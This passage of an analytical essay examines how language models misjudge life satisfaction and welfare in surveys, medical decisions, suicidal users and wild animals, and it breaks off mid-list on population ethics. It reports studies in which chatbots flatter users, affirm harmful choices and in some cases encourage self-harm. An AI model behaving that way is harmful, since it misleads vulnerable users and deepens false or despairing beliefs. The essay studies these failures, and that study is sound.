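On average, GPT and Llama missed the person's own answer by 1.57 points and Gemma missed it by 1.80. Two regressions, which are formulas that give each fact in the profile a fixed weight, missed by 1.37. The regressions had an advantage because the researchers had fitted them to other people's answers in the same survey. The models also had to answer from 0 to 10, while the survey's scale ran from 1 to 10. If a model gave the right answer but stretched it evenly over the longer scale, a 7 would become 6.7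 and a 1 would become 0, so part of the models' error may come from the mismatch.

To find the direction of the models' errors, which an average error does not show, the researchers compared how strongly each fact was related to people's real answers with how strongly it was related to the models' predictions, among people who were otherwise alike.

| Fact in the profile | Weight the models gave it | Whom this rates too low, compared with others |
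|---|---|---|
| Poor health | Too much | People in poor health |
| Unemployment | Too much | Unemployed people |
| Education | Too much, in three of the four models | People with little education |
| Income | Too little | People with high incomes |
| Sense of freedom | Too little | People who feel in control of their lives |

The models exaggerate the effect of poor health, much as healthy people did when they imagined life on dialysis. But a model that also gives income too little weight rates poor people too high compared with rich ones, so the two errors partly cancel for someone who is both ill and poor.

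Because the models understated the differences between countries, they also rated satisfaction too low in some countries and too high in others. They underestimated it in Mexico, Colombia and Peru, where people were much more satisfied than their circumstances would suggest. People in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe were much less satisfied, but the models rated them only slightly below average. Income also matters more to satisfaction in poorer countries, but the models gave it almost the same weight everywhere.

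The researchers tried to correct one of these errors by telling Claude that average life satisfaction is typically lower in sub-Saharan Africa than in most other regions. Its predictions for four African countries moved closer to people's real answers, though a gap remained. Its predictions also changed for Latin America and other regions that the added sentence didn't name. A hospital that corrected a model's judgments about one illness this way would therefore also need to check the model's judgments about other illnesses.

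One possible cause of the errors is that models rely on how similar two descriptions sound. To test this, the team gave the models fabricated research papers. In one set, people who listened to unicorn voices were more satisfied with life, and people with a dinosaur companion were less satisfied. The models then rated people with habits in between, such as befriending creatures that speak in riddles. In three of the four models, predictions changed gradually as the wording moved from unicorn voices to dinosaur companions, and the direction reversed when the papers' claims were reversed. The researchers see this as a failure to understand concepts. But a person who believed the papers might also guess that hearing from mythical beings is good for you, so the experiment doesn't clearly distinguish a superficial guess from a sensible one.

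### Why the least satisfied look worst predicted

All the models made their largest errors for people who rated their lives 4 or lower, and errors rose again for people who answered 10. A perfectly calibrated predictor would show much the same pattern, so these errors don't prove that the models can't recognise misery.

Suppose people's answers average 7, and a calibrated predictor explains a quarter of the variance in them. As with the calibrated judge in the first section, its *b* is then 0.25. If the relationship is a straight line,

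average prediction for people who report y = 7 + 0.25 × (y − 7)

| What people report | Average prediction | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | +3 |
| 5 | 6.5 | +1.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 9 | 7.5 | −1.5 |
| 10 | 7.75 | −2.25 |

A predictor can make the best use of the profile it is given and still overrate unhappy people by three points. Many people who rate their lives a 3 have ordinary jobs, health and incomes, and are miserable because of something that isn't in the profile, such as a recent bereavement. If a tester selects people because their answers are unusually low, most reasonable predictions for them will be too high.

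If the tester groups people by prediction instead, the errors cancel. The people this predictor rates 6 report 6 on average, though some say 3 and others say 9. Calibration requires this check. To run it, a hospital would average the self-ratings of all the patients whose lives a model rates 4. The model's 4s would be too low if that average were 5.5 and too high if it were 3.

The regressions in the 64-country study seem to have made the same U-shaped errors as the AI models, though the AI models' errors were more pronounced. This could be a real fault in the AI models, or it could mean only that they explained less of the variance. A predictor that explains a tenth of the variance could be perfectly calibrated and still predict an average of 6.6 for people who report a 3.

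This doesn't excuse the errors about countries and health, because the models were told each person's country and state of health. A predictor that uses its information well should get the average right for any large group it can identify. Grouping by prediction alone could hide these errors. If a model predicts 6 for Ethiopians who report an average of 5 and for an equal number of Mexicans who report an average of 7, its 6s look perfectly calibrated. A tester therefore has to check calibration within each group as well as overall.

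### Newer models and the right amount of spread

The four models in that study are now old. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, September 2026) repeated the exercise with six newer models and 93,901 people from 66 countries and territories. Powdthavee examined how much the predictions varied, not how accurate they were for individuals. He took the standard deviation of answers among people at the same income level and averaged it across ten levels.

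| | Spread | Smaller than people's by | Variance explained, if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's own answers | 2.17 | | |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.86 | 60% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.90 | 59% | 17% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.95 | 56% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.98 | 55% | 20% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.02 | 53% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.64 | 24% | 57% |

If a predictor is calibrated, the variance of its predictions divided by the variance of people's answers equals the share of the variance in those answers that it explains. The last column applies this rule. By this rule, the predictions of five of the six models could vary less than people's answers by about the right amount, given what a profile reveals. Powdthavee found that predictions from regressions fitted to the survey also varied less than people's answers.

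The spread of Gemini's predictions is the closest to that of people's actual answers, but its predictions may be the worst calibrated. Predictions spread that widely would be well calibrated only if they explained more than half of the variance in people's answers. If Gemini's errors followed a normal curve, they would then average about 1.1 points, well below the regressions' average of 1.37 in the earlier study. More likely, its predictions are too extreme or contain random variation. Powdthavee collected only one prediction for each person, so he couldn't measure how much a model's answer would change if he asked again.

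The right amount of spread depends on what the predictions are for. A doctor estimating one patient's satisfaction needs a prediction that stays close to the average unless the notes give a reason to depart from it. If a health service wants to count how many people are very dissatisfied, the predictions need to vary as much as people's answers do. Even a perfectly calibrated set of single guesses would make very dissatisfied people look much too rare. The models broadly identified the income levels where answers of 3 or below were most common, but they often got the number of such answers wrong.

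The instruction matters too, because Powdthavee asked for the answer each person would "most likely" give, which can differ from the average. If four of ten people with the same profile report 8, and the others report 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, the most likely answer is 8 but the average is 5.9. A model that correctly answered 8 would look about two points too optimistic to someone who expected an average.

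The newer models slightly exaggerated the link between income and satisfaction. People's satisfaction rose by 0.22 points for each step up the ten income levels, while the models' predictions rose by 0.24 to 0.28. The older study found that models gave income too little weight, but it compared people with the same education, health and employment. The newer comparison did not hold these constant, and richer people also had more schooling and better jobs. Claude's predictions rose by 0.26 points per step across real people's profiles, but by only 0.15 when Powdthavee changed nothing except the stated income. Much of the gap it predicted between rich and poor therefore came from other facts in the profiles. Models may give too little weight to income itself and too much to the things that accompany it.

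### Choosing between whole lives

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.4's choices between life stories with those of about 2,900 Americans. They used 28 stories, each a few paragraphs about one person's work, family, friendships, hobbies and death. They randomly varied some details, including income, age at death (from 60 to 90), and whether the story mentioned hardship at work or good health. Each respondent read pairs of stories and answered "Which life would you prefer for yourself?"

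GPT-5.4 made the same choices, once immediately and once after reasoning. Nobody had yet published the human results, so the model couldn't have learned them from its training text.

Two people who read the same pair agreed 61 per cent of the time. The model agreed with a person about 66 per cent of the time when it answered immediately and 68 per cent after reasoning. The model's choice therefore predicted a person's choice better than another person's did.

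Part of the reason is that the model is more consistent. When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice 74 per cent of the time, while the model repeated its choice more than 90 per cent of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues used these figures to separate inconsistency from real disagreement. They estimate that in an average pair, 80 per cent of people truly prefer one story and 20 per cent the other, so even a model that always picked the majority's favourite would be wrong about one person in five. They estimate that GPT-5.4 picks the majority's favourite 86 per cent of the time when answering immediately and 92 per cent after reasoning, both with a standard error of about 12 points.

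The model and the respondents differed more over how much each feature of a life was worth. The researchers measured the value of a longer life and of avoiding hardship at work in terms of income. After reasoning, GPT-5.4 valued a longer life more than twice as highly as people did. It also valued avoiding hardship about 75 per cent more, though that difference could be due to chance. When it answered immediately, it valued a longer life about 45 per cent more than people did and avoiding hardship about 30 per cent less, but neither difference was statistically clear. Reasoning made the model slightly better at predicting people's choices, but it seemed to make it worse at matching the trade-offs behind them.

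The order of the stories also affected the answers. When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, the effect was about five times as strong as in people and in the opposite direction. When it reasoned first, the effect was about 1.7 times as strong as in people and in the same direction. A tester should therefore present each pair of lives in both orders.

Telling the model each respondent's age, sex and family situation did not meaningfully improve its predictions, and neither did adding their attitudes to longevity, money, risk and hardship. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to predict a particular patient's treatment choices.

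Like other choices between lives, these choices can't show whether a model correctly judges lives to be good or bad on balance. The stories also describe people who had jobs and lived to at least 60, so most of their lives were probably well above neutral. A model could agree with people about which of two such lives is better but disagree with them about whether a life of constant pain is worth living.

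### Simulated respondents as caricatures

GPT-5.4 did well at predicting a typical person, but other studies suggest that models are much worse at predicting particular people. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) summarises 19 studies of "digital twins", which are models given detailed information about a real individual. It reports that the twins' answers had an average correlation of about 0.2 with those of the people they imitated, which accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variance.

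*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models with a much simpler lookup table, which gives the most common answer among real people of the same age, sex, education and so on. On questions about American social attitudes, the best model only matched the table, which was right 59 per cent of the time. On questions about values in 63 countries, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table. Larger models did not solve the problem.

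The models also exaggerated how much a person's group determines their answers, and Chen and colleagues call the simulated population a caricature. Political views explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 per cent of the variation in the simulated answers.

At first this seems to contradict the 64-country study, in which the models made countries look too similar. But the share of variation that a group explains depends on differences within groups as well as between them. In this invented example, a model makes two countries more alike on average and still turns them into caricatures:

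| | Real people | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Average satisfaction, country A and country B | 5 and 6 | 5.2 and 5.8 |
| Standard deviation within each country | 2 | 0.5 |
| Share of variation explained by country | 6% | 26% |
| People above 5.5, country A and country B | 40% and 60% | 27% and 73% |

The model shrinks the gap between the country averages from 1 point to 0.6, but it shrinks the differences within each country even more, so a person's country seems to matter more in its ratings than it really does. Similarly, a model might get disabled people's average satisfaction right while giving nearly all of them the same rating, which would be wrong for most of them.

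Chen and colleagues mostly studied attitudes and values, so models may not caricature life satisfaction to the same degree. Their results suggest a partial remedy, which is to ask for the probability of each possible answer instead of a single answer. This brought the models' overall spread of answers much closer to real people's. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions, the models scored 0.01 to 0.02 on the American questions when giving probabilities and 0.06 to 0.09 when giving single answers. But they still overstated the importance of groups and predicted individuals no better than the lookup table did.

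### Cheerful posts and low scores about disability

Studies of how models portray disabled people seem to disagree about the direction of the error. In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026), three models wrote social media posts that were far more positive than real ones. But in *Mining Impersonification Bias in LLMs via Survey Filling* (Bombieri and Rospocher, 2025), models posing as disabled people gave their lives lower scores than models posing as people in general did.

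The researchers told GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral to imagine being a person who was blind, deaf, autistic or depressed, had cerebral palsy, or had an unspecified disability. The models then wrote social media posts in which that person introduced themselves and described their day, feelings or experiences. The researchers compared these with about 1,250 posts by disabled people on Reddit forums. A program that scores the emotional tone of words rated at least 96 per cent of each model's posts as positive, but only about 47 per cent of the real ones. The models often wrote about gratitude, community and pride, while the real posts were more often about pain, doctors, jobs and money.

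The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. People often turn to such forums when something has gone wrong, while the models were prompted to introduce themselves to an audience. The tone of a post is therefore a weak guide to how good its author's life is. A deaf man might write an angry post about an employer and still rate his life 8 that evening. The three models are also old.

The researchers had four models each complete a 13-question questionnaire 200 times as a person living in the United States. Average life satisfaction ranged from 7.4 to 8.1, compared with 5.96 in a real survey. The models never gave low scores. They also invented the people whose lives they were rating. All were white and aged between 20 and 44, none was disabled, and most had degrees and full-time professional jobs. People like that may really be more satisfied than average, so some of the gap may come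 from whom the models imagined rather than from optimism about those people's lives.

When the prompt specified a person with a disability, every model gave lower satisfaction scores, and Gemma 3's fell from 7.4 to 4.3. These imagined people were also older, poorer, less educated and often divorced. The researchers didn't compare these scores with those of real disabled people, and the disability paradox alone isn't enough to tell us whether 4.3 is too low.

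The two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. The study of posts compared models with real disabled people, while the questionnaire research compared a model's disabled characters with its other characters. Bombieri and colleagues also made the second kind of comparison for posts and found the same pattern as in the questionnaires. All three models used more words associated with sadness, and fewer associated with joy, when posing as disabled people than when posing simply as "a person".

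Suppose people without disabilities rate their life satisfaction at 6.5 on average and people with disabilities rate theirs at 5.5, while a model's estimates average 8 and 6. The model overrates the lives of disabled people by half a point. It also doubles the gap between the groups from 1 point to 2, which makes disability look twice as harmful as it is. Whether the model seems too positive or too negative therefore depends on whether someone checks only its estimates for disabled people or only the gap.

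The format could add to the difference. Bombieri and colleagues suggest that post-training may discourage a model from writing anything bleak about a disadvantaged group. A model has many chances to sound encouraging in a post, but a number in a questionnaire has no tone. The same model might therefore give a hospital a warm paragraph about a patient's resilience and a low rating of her life.

The tone of models' replies can also become more negative when a question mentions disability. *AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) put paired questions to 21 models, such as how parents can support children's education at home, and how they can do so for children with vision impairments. When the question mentioned a disability, the reply scored at least 5 per cent lower for emotional tone in 50 to 62 per cent of pairs, depending on the model. This effect is smaller than it sounds, because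 if disability made no difference and tone varied at random, the score would still fall by that much in nearly half of the pairs. A reply about impairments may also contain more words that count as negative, even if it implies nothing bad about anyone's life.

Panda and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B sometimes suggested wheelchair access for blind people or screen readers for deaf people. A model that confuses disabilities when it gives advice may also confuse them when it judges how good someone's life is.

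### Whether the errors have one direction

The models' errors don't all run in the same direction. The models rated Ethiopians too high and Mexicans too low. They exaggerated the harm of poor health but underestimated how much feeling free matters. Imagined Americans were too satisfied on average, and disability lowered their scores. *Machine Bias* (2025) found similarly irregular errors in opinion surveys, where models' answers were strongly biased on each topic and varied too little, but the bias changed at random from one topic to the next.

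A uniform correction, such as subtracting half a point from every prediction, would therefore bring the models closer to Ethiopians' answers but take them further from Mexicans'. It would also leave the exaggerated penalty for poor health unchanged, since predictions for healthy and ill people would fall by the same amount. To correct a model's ratings of dialysis patients' lives, a developer needs the patients' own ratings, collected with the same wording and answer format that the hospital will use.

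No such ratings exist for people like the woman with severe brain damage. Her poor health might lead a model to rate her life too low, and a habit of encouraging language might lead it to describe her evenings with music too warmly. The survey results can't show which error would be larger in her case, because everyone in those surveys could answer.

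## Where a skewed judgment changes a recommendation

A model can misjudge a patient's life and still give her doctors the right advice. If it rates her days at +4 when they are really +5, it will probably still recommend treating her pneumonia, as it would have at +5. The error changes the recommendation only if it moves the rating past the point where a different action becomes better.

### When a small error matters

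Suppose a patient will die soon without a treatment that has a 50 per cent chance of giving her 24 more months. Her welfare in those months would be *v*, on a scale from −10 to +10 with a zero point of 0. The treatment is unpleasant and costs her as much as two months at −6, or 12 welfare-months. If only her welfare matters,

expected benefit = 0.5 × 24 × v − 12 = 12v − 12

and the treatment is worth having if *v* is above +1. Now suppose that a model rates every life one point too low.

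| True welfare | True expected benefit | Benefit using the model's rating | The model's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | +48 | +36 | Treat (right) |
| +1.5 | +6 | −6 | Don't treat (wrong) |
| −2 | −36 | −48 | Don't treat (right) |

The advice is wrong only for patients between +1 and +2. Each of them loses at most 12 welfare-months, and those closest to +1 lose almost nothing.

The losses become large when many cases share the error. If patients' welfare is normally distributed with a mean of +3 and a standard deviation of 3, about 12 per cent of them are between +1 and +2. Among 10,000 patients, the model would wrongly advise against treating nearly 1,200, who would lose about 7,000 welfare-months in total. A group of doctors might make as many mistakes, but some would be too gloomy and others too hopeful, so a second opinion could correct the first. Asking the same model again would usually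 produce the same mistake.

Errors also matter more when nobody can undo the action. Suppose a team can't tell whether a woman's days are worth +3 or −3, but a month of careful observation would show which. With continued feeding she would live for 24 months. If *q* is the chance that her days are good, feeding her for a month and then deciding has an expected value of

q × 24 × 3 − (1 − q) × 1 × 3 = 75q − 3

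Waiting a month is better than stopping now if *q* is above 4 per cent. If the team had to choose between stopping now and feeding her for all 24 months, feeding her would be better only if *q* were above 50 per cent. A pessimistic model that put *q* at 40 per cent instead of 60 would reverse the all-or-nothing decision, but waiting a month would still be better than stopping now. The argument for waiting is weaker if a bad month would be agony, because nobody can undo that either, or if the month is unlikely to reveal much.

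### Patients who cannot speak

Relatives and doctors already rely on their own impressions of the life of a patient who can't speak. In late 2022, a representative sample of American adults chose between comfort care and life-extending care for an imagined older person. Goldberg, Macis and colleagues (2025), in *Free-Text Responses in a Nationally Representative Experimental Survey*, analysed 3,931 written explanations of these choices. People weighed heavily how good they thought the person's life was, and chose comfort care more often for someone with dementia. Many relied on their own values or experiences instead of the person's stated wishes. One wrote of dementia that "there is not much life after that diagnosis". These were quick answers about strangers, and people might think differently about their own relatives.

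Doctors don't reliably correct for this. In an experiment described in *End-of-Life Care Decision-Making in Stroke*, clinicians read about imaginary critically ill patients, and their recommendations were no different when the description included the patient's values, as reported by the family. According to *Disability, Genetic Counseling, and Medical Education*, 82.4 per cent of 714 American physicians surveyed in 2021 thought that people with significant disabilities have a worse quality of life than other people. Disabled people rate their own quality of life about the same as other people rate theirs, or slightly lower.

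If a patient's daughter and doctor are both pessimistic and judge the patient's life to be bad, a model trained on writing by people like them may give the same answer. The medical team may then treat that answer as independent confirmation, even though all three judgments rest on the same assumption.

A judgment that is too positive can also harm a patient. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study of seriously ill patients, most of whom rated needing a feeding tube, a breathing tube or constant care as no better than death. Some were probably imagining conditions they had never lived with, and may have been too pessimistic, as healthy people were, by a wide margin, when they imagined life on dialysis. But others may have known exactly what they wanted to avoid. If a model bases its judgment only on the calm evenings in the notes of the woman with severe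 brain damage, it could recommend years of treatment that she would have hated.

### Predicting a choice instead of rating a life

Predicting what the patient would have chosen avoids the need to rate her life, but the two judgments can differ. A contented woman may refuse a ventilator on religious grounds, and a man whose days are mostly bad may want every available treatment so he can see his daughter graduate.

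*Going beyond "bad news"* summarises a 1991 study of older patients by Uhlmann. Physicians were less likely to favour life-sustaining treatment when they thought a patient's quality of life was poor, but the patients' own ratings of their quality of life were not associated with the treatment they wanted. Even if a model had rated these patients' lives perfectly, its ratings would have been a poor guide to their wishes.

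*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reviews two proposals for predicting such wishes. Annette Rid and David Wendler's Patient Preference Predictor (P3) would use surveys to find what people of a patient's age, sex and background tend to choose. Critics objected that this ignores the patient's own reasons, so Earp's group proposed a personalised version, the P4. It would further train a language model on material by or about the patient, such as emails and medical records.

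Earp and colleagues report that other researchers have built a preliminary prototype, using somewhat different methods, with an accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent. Its developers say this is at least as good as typical estimates of human surrogates' accuracy.

The prototype's 70.6 per cent accuracy doesn't show whether its errors lean in one direction. Of every 1,000 predictions, 294 are wrong. All 294 could be predictions of refusal for patients who wanted treatment, or the errors could be evenly divided between wrong predictions of refusal and of acceptance. The accuracy should also be compared with how often patients make the most common choice. If 70 per cent of patients refuse a certain treatment, a system that always predicts refusal is right 70 per cent of the time without using any information about individual patients.

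Nobody can check a prediction directly with a patient who has lost the ability to decide. Even if she recovers, her illness may have changed what she wants. Earp and colleagues suggest testing predictors on people who can still answer questions about hypothetical illnesses, and where possible on people who are about to lose capacity. Researchers have long used hypothetical illnesses to test relatives' predictions. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes an analysis of 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates guessed the patients' answers to 151 scenarios.

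A woman who says she would refuse dialysis may be imagining a much worse life than most dialysis patients have. If so, a perfect predictor of her choices would reproduce her mistake. Defenders of substituted judgment can reply that people are entitled to make medical decisions on imperfect forecasts, as they do when they are well. Someone who cares more about the patient's best interests will want to know how dialysis patients actually feel.

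*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) raises a different objection. If the patient's emails contain clear evidence of what she wanted, her family should read them, because a model trained on them loses the date, the audience and whether she was joking. If the emails contain no such evidence, the model has to rely on patterns in its general training text. For example, it might predict that she would refuse life support because people who ordered Chinese takeaways and watched horror films, as she did, tended to refuse it. The prediction would imitate her writing style, so it might seem more personal than it was.

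The two sides also disagree about how accurate a P4 is likely to be. Earp and colleagues cite a study in which models given interviews with people predicted those people's attitudes and preferences with about 85 per cent accuracy. Marchegiani replies that those models were given the whole interview, whereas a P4 would have to learn from years of messages through training and would probably do worse. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that finds and quotes a patient's relevant statements, with their dates and sources.

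The search tool can't supply missing evidence, though it makes the gap obvious. It could also mislead if the patient wrote about illness only when she was frightened. *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, from Earp's group at the National University of Singapore, describes a version that learns people's priorities by taking them through scenarios. This may fill some of the gaps in advance by producing relevant evidence while people can still correct it.

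### One model's leaning in every case

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), Chandak, Alkin and colleagues tested how consistently models give advice when doctors disagree. They gave 12 models and 25 American physicians 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. One dilemma was whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital involuntarily. Each model answered every case ten times.

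In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70 per cent of the physicians favoured the same option. But a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82 per cent of cases, and its answers did not vary more when the physicians disagreed more. The models usually mentioned considerations on both sides and then recommended the same option again, so a balanced explanation did not indicate a close decision.

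Chandak and colleagues also estimated how much weight each model gave to four values: the patient's wishes (autonomy), the patient's good, avoiding harm, and fairness. They labelled each option by whether it promoted or violated each value, then found the weights that best explained a model's choices. Eight of the 12 models were within the range of the individual physicians. The other four gave autonomy between 6.1 and 12.8 per cent of the total weight, compared with 43.7 per cent for the physicians as a group.

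The less weight a model gives to a patient's wishes, the more its advice depends on its own judgment of what is good for her. A skewed judgment of her life could therefore do more harm in those four models. But the estimates are rough. When other physicians relabelled the options, the ranking of the four values stayed the same for only two of the 12 models, though the comparison between models and physicians was more stable.

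The models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did, so patients as a whole might encounter a variety of views. But patients at a hospital that buys only one model all encounter the same leaning.

### Labels for a model's values

*Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels*, published in NEJM AI in January 2026, proposes a "Values In the Model" label that would show how a clinical AI system behaves when values conflict. It might show, for example, that a system tends towards aggressive treatment, or puts preventing harm above autonomy. Developers would disclose any viewpoint they had built in, and testers would give the system a library of cases and compare its answers with those of patients, clinicians, insurers and others.

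One of the proposal's cases is a young woman in hospital with heart complications from anorexia who refuses nutritional supplements. Clinicians split on whether to feed her by tube against her will, with 47 per cent stressing her autonomy and 53 per cent the need to prevent imminent harm. Fourteen language models were also divided. The advice her doctors received could therefore depend on which model the hospital chose, and without a label the doctors wouldn't know that.

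*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) provides some first data for such labels. Four models recommended treatment for a cancer patient and a heart patient, and scored how aggressive their own recommendations were on a scale from 1 to 5. When the patient had stated no preferences, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2. Basu then added statements of the patient's values, such as caring more about quality of life than length of life. All responses acknowledged these values, but the models' scores moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average.

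Two patients and one answer per condition are too little data to support a real label. A small change may also be appropriate if the medical evidence strongly favours one treatment. GPT-5.2 scored 4 for the heart patient and 3 for the cancer patient, so a single "aggressiveness" score could mislead staff on a cancer ward.

A label of this kind would also leave out how a model judges lives. Two models might both recommend comfort care for the woman with brain damage, one because it gives great weight to what she would probably have chosen, and the other because it rates her present days as miserable. The label "conservative" would fit both. If a nurse then reported that the woman enjoyed her music more than the notes suggested, the second model should change its advice, but the first might have no reason to. The label would be more useful if it listed the model's ratings of standard lives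 and its zero point separately from its treatment preferences.

### Users in despair

When a man asks a chatbot late at night whether his life is worth living, the chatbot may know only what he writes about his life in that mood. A briefing from Stanford cites OpenAI's estimate that more than a million users show suicidal intent each week. A fault that affected one in a thousand of them would affect over a thousand people a week, and any resulting death would be irreversible.

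Agreement can mislead him even if the chatbot invents nothing. Suppose he is 60 per cent sure that his situation won't improve. He assumes that the chatbot would agree with him 80 per cent of the time if he were right and 20 per cent of the time if he were wrong. By Bayes' theorem, one agreeing reply should make him 86 per cent sure:

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.86

If the chatbot agrees a second time and he counts that as new evidence, he will be 96 per cent sure. But if it agrees with whatever he writes, its replies are not evidence about his future, and he should still be 60 per cent sure.

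*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how a chatbot that validates a user's claims can make even a perfectly rational person too confident of something false. The paper is about delusions, such as a belief in an outlandish discovery. A chatbot can also validate the claim that "nothing will ever get better", but nobody has shown that despair grows in the same way.

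Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Science* that sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users, is pervasive in AI responses and that users prefer it, so companies have little incentive to reduce it. According to Stanford's 2026 account of the study, models often affirmed users' choices even when the users described harmful or illegal behaviour. The study concerned advice about conflicts with other people, and models may be more careful when a user mentions suicide.

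Chatbots aren't always careful enough. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. According to Stanford's summary of the project, signs of sycophancy appeared throughout the delusional conversations, and in some acute cases the chatbot encouraged thoughts of self-harm or violence. Because the researchers chose people who reported harm, the logs are evidence that this happens but can't be used to estimate how often.

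Too much cheerfulness is also a risk. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), some models responded to simulated users in distress by encouraging risky decisions, while others kept the conversation light and ignored the distress. Someone told that everything will be fine may conclude that nobody has understood him. Sentio's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* reports that the chatbot named a specific source of help, such as a crisis line, in 41 per cent of its responses, and was much less likely to do so after a user expressed hopelessness than after a user disclosed a past suicide attempt. Such a system may therefore underestimate the urgency when someone asks whether life is worth living.

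The coding scheme in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* distinguishes validating the feelings behind thoughts of self-harm from validating the act. Judging the person's life as a whole is separate from both. A chatbot can tell someone that their exhaustion makes sense without agreeing that their life is bad on balance. One evening's messages are very poor evidence for that judgment. Such warmth can matter to people. One participant in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health concerns, wrote, "Everyone tears me down, AI build me up."

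The right advice is the same whether his past year was worth +3 or −3. He needs someone to take his pain seriously and help him reach a person he trusts, or a crisis or emergency service, that night. Suicidal despair often passes, and his life may improve in ways he can't imagine now. The chatbot also needs to encourage contact with other people rather than offer itself as a substitute. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) distinguishes the two by recording whether a reply's positive words are about talking to the chatbot or about contacting someone else.

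### Animals in the wild

A conservation group might ask a model whether restoring a wetland would be good for the frogs that would live there. A million more frogs would add welfare if the average frog's life is good on balance and add suffering if it is bad, though there may be other reasons to go ahead. The model's recommendation can therefore depend on whether it judges that life to be good or bad, and frogs can't report on their lives to confirm or correct the judgment.

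The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995) that suffering probably exceeds enjoyment in nature. Many species produce far more offspring than can survive, so failures greatly outnumber successes. In his evolutionary model, enjoyment rewards success, suffering punishes failure, and producing either uses the body's resources. From this he concluded that total suffering would be greater.

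In 2019, Zach Groff and Ng himself published a correction, *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* They had found an error in the model, and without it the model no longer favoured either answer. A simplified version shows why. Suppose 100 animals fail for each one that succeeds. Success brings enjoyment *E*, failure brings suffering *S*, and evolution needs a fixed gap between the two to motivate the animals. Because failure is so common, the cheapest arrangement makes each failure hurt less than each success pleases. How much less depends on how fast the cost of a feeling rises with its intensity. If the cost is proportional to intensity raised to the power *k*, the cheapest arrangement satisfies

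E^(k−1) = 100 × S^(k−1)

| k | Suffering in each failure | Total suffering in 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | E / 10,000 | E / 100 |
| 2 | E / 100 | E |
| 3 | E / 10 | 10E |

Suffering can be a hundredth of enjoyment, equal to it, or ten times as great, depending on *k*. Nobody has measured *k* for frogs. The model also assumes that feelings track reproductive success this closely, which they may not.

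Heather Browning and Walter Veit go further in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare* (2023), arguing that the usual evidence for widespread suffering is weak and that wild animals' lives may often be much better than people assume. Death counts, for instance, show little about how long the dying animals suffered or whether very young ones could feel anything. But Browning and Veit mainly want better measurements, because without them intuitions can support either conclusion. On this evidence, a model is overconfident if it tells the conservation group without qualification that wild lives are mostly suffering or mostly good.

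Very little is known about models' actual answers. The closest experiment is *HarvestBench* (2026), by Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, which tested whether nine models driving tractors in a simulated corn harvest would use extra fuel to avoid killing animals. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or go around it, which usually took two more units. The tractors had more than enough fuel to finish the harvest without killing anything.

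Nine models each steered a tractor with animals and rocks in its path. When the instructions said that the model's morality would count towards its score, without defining morality, GPT-5.6 Terra drove over the animal in 0.4 per cent of encounters and GPT-4o mini in 98.8 per cent. When the instructions didn't mention morality, the six reasoning models with usable results did so in at least 84 per cent. All nine models avoided the rocks, which would have damaged the tractor, so they were able to use the controls.

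Every model killed wild animals more often than farm animals, by 0.6 to 24.5 percentage points. The models also killed boars more often than pigs, and Brazilek and colleagues suggest that they were partly protecting the farm's property. So the models may not think wild lives are worse, although a reader who knew Ng's argument might infer this from the results. Sparing a pig also doesn't show that a model thinks the pig has a good life, since someone can believe that farm pigs suffer terribly and still refuse to run one over. To learn how models judge animals' lives, researchers would have to ask about the lives and about killing separately.

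### Whole populations

For a population of *N* lives, total welfare is *N* times the average. A judge with an offset of *a* gets

estimated total = N × (true average + a)

If a billion animals have lives averaging +0.3, an offset of −0.5 turns a total of +300 million into −200 million. Rating more lives makes the wrong sign look more certain, because averaging reduces random error but not the offset. If each rating also has a random error of about 3 points, the average over a million lives has a random error of only about 0.003 points, but it is still off by 0.5.

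The stakes would be highest in decisions about which populations should exist at all. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest essay, warns that total utilitarianism is influential at AI companies. Total utilitarians want to maximise the sum of pleasure minus suffering across all sentient beings, whatever their species. The essay's worry can be put in four steps:

1. Every being's welfare counts equally.
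2. AI systems might one day be sentient, very numerous, and capable of much more pleasure than humans for the same resources.
3. The greatest total would then come from giving nearly all resources to AI systems.
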